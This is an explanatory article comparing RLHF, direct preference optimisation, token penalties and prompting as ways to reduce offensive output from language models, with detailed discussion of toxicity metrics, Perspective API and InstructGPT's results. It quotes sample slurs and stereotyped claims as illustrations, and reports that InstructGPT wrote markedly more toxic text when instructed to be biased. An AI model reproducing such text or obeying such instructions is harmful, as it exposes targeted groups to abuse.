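# Keeping language models from producing offensive text: human-feedback training, direct preference optimisation, word penalties and prompting compared

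## What is offensive text, and why do language models produce it?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing, much of it from the internet, and that writing includes insults, slurs and hatred. After this first training, a model can reproduce all of them, sometimes in reply to polite text.

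Developers have four main ways to prevent offensive text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without learning a separate reward. Token penalisation lowers the probability of chosen words while the model writes. Prompting gives the model instructions on how to behave before it answers. Each method can let abusive text through, and each can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

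### Kinds of offence

Profanity is swearing, whether or not it is aimed at anyone. "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" may offend some readers, but it attacks nobody. An insult, such as "You make me sick", has a target. Both examples come from *HateCheck* (2020), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, a set of short test sentences for software that detects hate speech. *HateCheck* defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of people for belonging to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. Under this definition, "You make me sick" is not hate speech. Neither is another test sentence, "Artists are parasites to our society", because a profession is not a protected characteristic. Replacing "artists" with the name of a religious group would make the sentence hate speech.

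Other people define the boundary differently. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations gives a broad working definition (any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are) and acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal one. Researchers also disagree. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compares the labels in 18 datasets of abusive text. One dataset uses "hate speech" only for threats and incitement to violence, and labels humiliation and insults "offensive language", while several others call all of it hate speech. A detector trained on one of these datasets learns that dataset's definition, so two studies can report different amounts of hate speech in the same text even if neither made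 a mistake.

Text can also be offensive without containing any offensive words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives this example, which sounds almost sociological: "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." Language models can produce such text in bulk. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with examples of veiled hostility and of neutral remarks about minority groups. They collected about 274,000 statements, roughly half of them toxic, and 98.2% of the whole collection contained no profanity or slurs. Human annotators still labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech.

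The share of offensive text that is implied varies between datasets. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) gives it as 34% of the offensive texts in one common dataset, 35% of the toxic texts in another and 87% of the hateful texts in a third. The third dataset, *Latent Hatred* (2021), was built to study coded hate, so its figure should not be read as an estimate for the internet. But even in the other two, about a third of the offensive material is largely beyond the reach of a list of forbidden words.

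Word lists also go wrong in the opposite direction, because one sentence can do several jobs. Take "Here come the queers":

- Shouted from a passing car, it is abuse.
- On a banner at the head of a Pride march, it is reclaimed speech: members of a group have taken over a word once used against them.
- In a witness statement ("He shouted 'Here come the queers'"), it is quotation.
- In the reply "'Here come the queers' isn't funny, stop posting it", it is counter-speech, meaning speech that opposes hate and often has to repeat it.

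The words are the same all four times, but the cases differ in who is speaking, to whom, and whether the speaker is using the phrase or talking about it. Software has trouble with that last distinction, between use and mention. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested three OpenAI models on hateful statements and on replies that repeated parts of them in order to object. GPT-4, the best of the three overall, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies. On the more practical task of identifying hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies.

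People also find it hard to agree on what is offensive. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities to judge posts containing slurs that their own community has partly reclaimed. Agreement within the communities ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research groups, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, such low agreement is a problem for any method that assumes each sentence has one correct label.

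### How a model picks its next word

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be a single token, or it may be two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit *z* and divides by the total:

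$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The men started to", and pretend the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Next token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| leave | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| fight | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Subtracting 2 from the logit of "fight" is a simple example of token penalisation. It lowers the token's probability from 0.09 to about 0.01, and the probabilities of the other two tokens rise to make up the difference.

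The program still has to choose a token using these probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many rules for doing so. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "talk". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "fight" comes up roughly one time in eleven. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes two common adjustments. Temperature divides every logit by a constant before softmax; a temperature of 0.5 would cut the probability of "fight" to under 0.02. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "fight" is excluded because "talk" and "leave" together reach 0.91.

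The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a single draw can affect every token after it. After "fight", for example, "each other" is a more likely continuation than "about the weather". No step in this process checks whether the finished sentence is suitable to show a reader.

### Where the abuse comes from

The logits come from the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random and are mostly set during pretraining. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training aims to reduce the average loss. In the example above, if the original web page continued with "talk",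 the loss is 0.4. If it continued with "fight", the loss is 2.4, and the program adjusts the weights to make "fight" more likely next time. The program applies the same rule to an encyclopaedia article and a racist rant. Llama 3 was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is an older study, but it shows the problem that later methods were developed to address. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had four models complete the first half: GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 from OpenAI, and CTRL from Salesforce. An automatic classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how rude or abusive it seemed, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. Over 25 attempts per opening, GPT-1 produced at least one toxic continuation for 60% of the non-toxic openings, GPT-3 and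 CTRL for 50%, and GPT-2 for 48%. GPT-3 and GPT-2 had similar rates even though GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested.

Looking for at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts is a harsh test, and the rate for a single attempt is much lower. When Surana and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 in 2026 with one continuation per opening, about 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. Both figures are for pretrained models without the further training that chat assistants now receive.

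Gehman and colleagues used top-p sampling with the threshold at 0.9, which discards the least probable tokens at each step. The tokens that made up the abuse were therefore among the model's more probable choices, so occasional draws of very improbable tokens can't be the main cause.

The training data is a more likely cause. The same classifier rated 4.3% of the roughly 8 million documents in GPT-2's training corpus as toxic, which is well over 300,000 documents, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when collecting it. Gehman and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled experiment. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on roughly 150,000 documents, once with very toxic ones and once with very clean ones. The share of innocent openings that led to at least one toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77% after training on the toxic documents and fell to 23%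 after training on the clean ones. So the data matters a great deal, although further training on clean documents did not eliminate toxic output. Web text is not the only source of the problem, since GPT-1, the worst of the four models, was trained on books.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 openings that drew a very toxic continuation (0.9 or higher) from all the unmodified models. Many of these openings were toxic themselves. The non-toxic ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off in the middle of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A plausible explanation is that the models predict what follows such text on the web, where a quotation mark often introduces somebody's angry words and "full of" has a well-known rude ending.

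Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies. Preference data comes next, and each example contains two replies to one prompt and a label for the better one. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, making the rude continuation less probable without necessarily removing the model's ability to produce it.

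### Where one can intervene

The path from web page to reader offers five places to step in. The four methods occupy three of them.

| Place | Method | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering out toxic documents | The developer |
| Weights | RLHF, DPO | The developer; a company that has the weights |
| Choice of each token | Token penalisation | The developer; a company that runs the model itself |
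| Prompt | Written instructions | The developer; a company building on the model; a user, within their own messages |
| Finished text | A separate filter that blocks or replaces it | The developer; a company building on the model |

Filtering the data requires pretraining the model again, which is very expensive. It can also make the model somewhat less capable, and Surana and colleagues note that the model still produces some toxic output. Most effort therefore goes into the later stages.

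Token penalisation has become harder for many practitioners to use since 2020. Gehman and colleagues recommended methods of this type because they require no training, which put them within reach of many practitioners. That still holds for anyone with a copy of the model. But these methods need the logits, or at least the probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues observe that most people now use models through services that accept and return only text. When Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's interface did not expose probabilities for the full vocabulary, so they had to work with the top 100 tokens at each step. A company that rents a model can penalise tokens only to the extent that the provider's settings allow.

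Instructions need no such access, which is much of their appeal. A company building on somebody else's model typically writes a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The product's users can ask for clean language in the conversation but usually cannot edit the system prompt.

Filters on the finished text work with any model because they need only the text, but they can misjudge words whose offensiveness depends on context. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran 300 social media posts containing slurs through several moderation systems. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It was designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, which may partly explain the result, but a company that used it to screen posts would block reclaimed uses by the people the slurs target.

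These limits on access don't apply to models with downloadable weights. Anyone with the hardware can retrain such a model, penalise its tokens or rewrite its system prompt, and can just as easily remove protections someone else added.

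## How is offensiveness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

If a model writes something abusive once in fifty attempts, researchers need thousands of attempts to tell whether a new method has made abuse less frequent. Reading them all is slow and expensive, and reading large amounts of abuse can harm people, so researchers leave most of the scoring to software. For years they usually used Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The 2020 experiments on GPT-2 and its contemporaries used Perspective scores. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

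### The RealToxicityPrompts test

In this test, a model completes half-sentences taken from web pages. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. When they scored the first halves alone, 21,744 counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of each half-sentence, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every one.

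Two numbers summarise the results. For expected maximum toxicity, the researcher takes the highest of the 25 scores for each opening and averages these maxima over all the openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation *j* of opening *i*, and there are *N* openings, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij}$$

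$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\text{number of openings with } \max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5}{N}$$

On the non-toxic openings, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51. On the toxic openings, the figures were 88% and 0.75. Similar scores can affect the two measures differently. If the worst continuation of one opening scores 0.49 and the worst of another scores 0.51, the two openings add almost the same amount to expected maximum toxicity, but only the second counts towards toxicity probability.

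Both measures rise with the number of continuations generated per opening. Suppose each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98²⁵, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one toxic continuation is about 40%. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that includes a version of this test, uses only five continuations per opening, so the same model would have a toxicity probability of about 10%.

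This calculation assumes that every opening is equally risky. If half the openings never led to toxic text and the other half did so 4% of the time, the overall rate would still be 2%, but the toxicity probability over 25 attempts would be 32%. A published toxicity probability therefore can't be converted into a rate per reply. HELM's main measure, toxic fraction, avoids this problem because it is the share of all continuations that are toxic.

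None of these measures tests whether the continuation is useful, so a model that answered every opening with the same polite apology would get a nearly perfect score.

### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and a few other attributes separately, but most research uses only the toxicity score.

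Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. The review is a position paper arguing that researchers should own their measuring tools, and it concentrates on Perspective's failures. They acknowledge that Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies publish about comparable products, which makes its faults easier to find.

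Perspective scores each text without its context, so "Here come the queers" gets the same score whether someone shouts it from a car or paints it on a Pride banner. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. A 20-token continuation is too short to be affected, but a chat assistant's reply can run to several paragraphs, and an insult past the limit would not change the score.

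The training labels are also flawed. Under the published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive people away. But the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could be labelled toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also question the premise that toxic comments make people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

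The score is also easy to misread. It estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) cites this distinction in explaining its choice of a different tool. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that only some readers understand.

A toxicity score can overstate the probability that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. A toxic text is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. In a collection where only 5% of the texts are toxic, there are 19 harmless texts for each toxic one, so only 9 in 28 of the texts scoring 0.9, about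 a third, would be toxic. By the same reasoning, the less toxic text a model writes, the larger the share of false alarms among its flagged outputs.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's judgements with their own. They agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2. The classifier was therefore less reliable on the kind of text that the test uses it to grade, although both figures are imprecise because the samples were small.

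Agreement gets much worse when researchers use the toxicity score to measure something else. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective detected political incivility with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of at most 0.33, whatever threshold the researchers chose. Some papers still use the toxicity score to measure incivility or hate speech without mentioning the difference.

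### Silent retraining and the end of the service

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it, and offered no way to request an older version. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it meant that the same text could get different scores in different years.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring text from earlier studies. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts openings, which were first scored in 2020. The number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% reduction, though those two counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Scores for the full sentences changed even more. Of the roughly 25,000 sentences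 originally in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 still scored that high.

Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in the HELM benchmark, which was only about six months old. On toxic fraction, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, even though its outputs were unchanged. The least toxic models barely moved, so the benchmark still identified the best performers.

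Comparisons of detoxification methods were just as vulnerable to changes in Perspective. UDDIA, a method only a few months old at the time, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text and got 0.236. If a new method had then scored 0.28, it would have looked better than UDDIA's published result, even though UDDIA did better when the same version of Perspective scored both.

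Perspective will have no further versions. Its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind and says it will not directly help users move to a replacement. Researchers were still using Perspective in January 2026, when *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* applied it to seven models.

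From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new model with Perspective or check an old score. Comparisons within one study, where the researchers scored every method at about the same time, will remain as reliable as before. To compare methods across studies, researchers will need the original outputs so that they can score old and new text with the same new tool. If the original researchers never released those outputs, someone will have to run the old method again.

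Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective. The archive cannot provide scores for text written after August 2026.

### When one classifier does every job

A developer can use the same classifier to filter training data, provide the reward during training, and grade the finished model. The classifier will then repeat any filtering errors when it grades the model.

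A classifier might flag all swearing but miss insults in polite language. As a filter, it would remove "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" from the training data but leave in the claim that a group is poor because its members don't value education. As a reward, it would train the model not to swear. As the final test, it would give the model an excellent score even though the model still makes the claim about the group.

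Some early evidence relies on the same tool for training and evaluation. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on documents with low Perspective scores, then used Perspective to grade the result. The improvement was large and shouldn't be dismissed, but some of it may come from the model learning to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless text. The test can't separate this effect from a real reduction in offensive text. Hartmann and colleagues find the same pattern in the wider literature, where researchers used Perspective to label datasets, trained models on those labels, and then evaluated the models with Perspective.

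A different grader helps only if it makes different errors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate-speech detectors on text written by language models, using reference labels from an OpenAI model. OpenAI's moderation tools were among the best detectors, and the study suggests a likely reason is that the labels and the tools both relied on OpenAI models.

### Open classifiers and model judges

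Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Anyone can download and keep a copy of Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, so it can't change unannounced. But its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so replacing Perspective with Detoxify largely keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and convenient, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can likewise change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google are downloadable models that take a written policy along with the text, so researchers can choose their own definition of offence, and two studies can use the same classifier with different policies.

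A fixed version of a detector also has a drawback, because the language models whose output it scores keep changing. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors had more difficulty with hate speech from newer models, which have a wider vocabulary.

The other replacement is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. The researcher gives it the text, a definition of toxicity and a scale, and asks for a rating. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested this method in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They then collected ratings from all 120 combinations of ten recent models, three prompts of different lengths and four numerical scales.

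On average, a judge's overall rating differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Perspective rated the sentences 0.82 points too low and Detoxify 1.03. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers had to convert Perspective's and Detoxify's scores, which are likelihoods between 0 and 1, to a severity scale. The sentences were also short and written by another language model, Grok 4.1, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Even so, the judges' advantage is large, and it persisted when their prompts contained no examples.

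The low average hides larger errors on individual sentences. A judge that rates one sentence a point too high and the next a point too low has an average bias of zero. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore also measured the size of the error on each sentence, regardless of direction, and it averaged more than half a point for 83% of the toxicity judges. Such errors matter little when estimating how toxic a model is overall, but they matter more when the judge's rating is used to decide whether to block a particular reply.

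Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. Changing only the numerical scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of the problems came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overestimated toxicity, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". No model was consistently the best judge. Six of the ten came first in at least one set-up, but one of these, GLM-5.3, came first in four and ninth in two others. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging the ratings of three different models, which reduced the deviation from the human ratings by 35%.

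Evidence from other languages is mixed but mostly favourable to model judges. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared measures of toxicity in nine languages and found that a specialised classifier beat all the model judges only in Chinese. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human labels on 3,000 outputs in English and South Asian languages. Agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

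Judges also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of models labelling BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers in which many questions invite harmful replies. Each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. The share would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, but a change of judge could still reverse the order of two detoxification methods that differ by a percentage point or two.

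### When the human raters disagree

All these tools take human opinion as the standard, and people disagree about what is offensive. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, agreement among the raters was 0.68 for toxicity, compared with 0.86 for whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion rather than carelessness. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's ratings varied with their own experience of harassment, whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target, and their attitude to filtering online discussion. Even when raters all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

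When raters disagree, researchers usually average their ratings or take a majority vote, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two raters call a comment toxic, a third calls it harmless, and the judge calls it toxic. The judge agrees perfectly with the majority label, but only one of the three pairs of human raters agrees. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooled labels of this kind often made judges appear to match or surpass people in rating software documentation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results show a similar effect. Their toxicity judges agreed with the human average at 0.91 to 0.94, far above the 0.68 among the raters, but an average of 15 ratings is much more stable than any single rating.

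A fairer comparison is between the judge and one person at a time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) made this comparison for ratings of how severe unsafe replies were, on a five-point scale. The judge and a person gave the same rating 86.7% of the time, and two people did so 84.3% of the time. The difference means little with only 80 samples, but the results suggest that a good judge can disagree with people about as often as they disagree with each other.

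Texts that divide human raters also tend to divide model judges. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models agreed much less with human raters, and less with each other, on texts that the humans disagreed about. Many apparent errors may therefore reflect ambiguity in the text or in the instructions. Better instructions can remove some of this ambiguity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that human raters sometimes chose one category of harm where several applied. The model judges avoided this error because they answered a separate question about each category.

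People who understand the question still disagree about whether a reclaimed slur is offensive, so clearer instructions won't settle it. A language model used as a judge can hide this disagreement. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, found that language models were less accurate on offensive-language examples that divided human raters, but were often highly confident about them. Training the models on such examples improved their accuracy and their match with human judgement.

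An average rating also hides disagreement. A rating of 4 out of 7 could mean that everyone found a comment moderately offensive, or that half the raters found it harmless and the other half found it vile. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a successor to Perspective report how far people agree. A comment that divided raters would then be shown as contested, and a developer would have to decide whose objections count.

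## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback make a model less offensive?

In RLHF, the developer hires people to compare replies, trains a second model to predict which reply they would choose, and then adjusts the language model's weights so that it writes replies the second model scores highly. The language model becomes more polite if these people prefer polite replies, but their choices don't discourage it from writing veiled insults that they overlook.

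The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later systems use the same basic method.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward

The first step is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good replies, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such replies. This step uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on much better text. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference model for the rest of the process.

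For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

These pairs train the reward model. It starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, but the developers replace its last layer so that it gives a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*. To connect rewards to people's choices, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

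$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is the softmax formula applied to two replies instead of a whole vocabulary of tokens. Suppose a customer complains angrily about a late parcel, and the reward model gives a polite reply +1 and a rude one −1. The formula predicts that a labeller will choose the polite reply 88% of the time. The loss is −log *P* for whichever reply the labeller chose, so it is 0.13 if they chose the polite reply and 2.13 if they chose the rude one. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average loss over all the pairs.

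The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 11 and 9 would fit the labeller's choice exactly as well as +1 and −1. A high reward therefore means that people would prefer this reply to the alternatives, but they may still find it unacceptable. If both replies insult the customer, for example, the labeller would still choose the milder insult.

The formula also gives two replies closer rewards when labellers disagree about which is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If 73% of labellers prefer one reply to another, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1, and the model has no record of who the other 27% were. For a reclaimed slur, they might be the only labellers from the community concerned. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving more weight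 to labellers from a minority group when the text affects that group. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so they couldn't have seen disagreement on those pairs.

### Training against the reward, with a penalty for drifting

In the last step, the model receives a prompt and writes a complete reply, and the reward model scores it. The training program makes the reply more probable if its score is above a baseline, such as the average score of other replies to the same prompt, and less probable if it is below. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm built on this idea that keeps training more stable. No person reads the replies at this stage, so the program can process far more of them than labellers could.

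A model trained only to raise its reward may end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. Writing π for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

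The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from the reference. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

This objective has an exact ideal solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model takes each reply's original probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) write out the proof in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. With some rearranging, the objective becomes

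$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. (DPO starts from the same solution but skips the separate reward model.)

Suppose the angry customer can get only two replies. The reference model writes the rude one, which has a reward of −1, with probability 0.2 and the polite one, which has a reward of +1, with probability 0.8.

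| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal probability, β = 0.5 | Ideal probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 0.2 | −1 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Polite | 0.8 | +1 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

With β = 0.5, the rude reply gets a weight of 0.2 × e⁻², or 0.027, and the polite one gets 0.8 × e², or 5.91. Dividing 0.027 by the sum of the two weights gives the share of replies that are rude, about 0.5%. With β = 2, the weights are 0.121 and 1.319, and about 8% of replies are still rude.

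No positive β brings rudeness down to zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, so the ideal model can write any reply that the reference model could. At β = 0.5, a model that was never rude would score 0.888 on the objective, while the ideal model scores 0.891. The never-rude model scores lower because removing the last half per cent of rudeness would increase the KL penalty slightly more than the reward.

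In practice, developers have used much smaller values of β. Ouyang and colleagues got the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones at 0 and 2. At 0.02, the formula would make the rude reply in the example so improbable that nobody would see it. Real models don't get that close to the ideal solution, partly because developers stop training long before then, and partly because the reward model doesn't reliably give every rude reply a low score.

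### The InstructGPT toxicity experiment

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether all this made GPT-3 less toxic. They took 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen to cover the whole range from harmless to very toxic, and had each model continue them under three conditions. In the neutral condition the model received only the opening. In the other two it also received an instruction, either to be respectful or to be as biased as possible. Perspective scored the continuations. The average scores for the largest models, with 175 billion weights, were:

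| Model | Neutral | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 after demonstrations only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Its average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's when told to be respectful and 40% higher when told to be biased. Human labellers rated continuations of 1,729 of the openings and also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without any instruction.

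The likely explanation is that the contractors rewarded helpfulness instead. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put it first, even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions, and did so whether it was told to be respectful or biased. GPT-3 barely responded to the respectful instruction.

In the middle row of the table, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning, had lower toxicity than InstructGPT in the neutral and biased conditions and nearly the same toxicity in the respectful one. On this test, the reward model and PPO did almost nothing to make the text less offensive, but they did make the replies much more useful. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time on ordinary customer prompts, and also preferred them to the demonstration-only model's replies. In the human ratings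 of toxicity, the demonstration-only model was the least toxic, but its continuations also fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that some of these continuations were very short or broken.

RLHF needed little computing power compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day) and the demonstration stage took 4.9, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The human work was harder to organise, since Ouyang and colleagues had to screen the contractors, write detailed instructions for them and answer their questions in a shared chat room.

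The first versions also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't fix this. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage recovered much of the lost performance, and InstructGPT is the version trained this way. Toxicity scores were about the same with and without the mixture, even though pretraining text is where the abuse came from.

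### Training against harm directly

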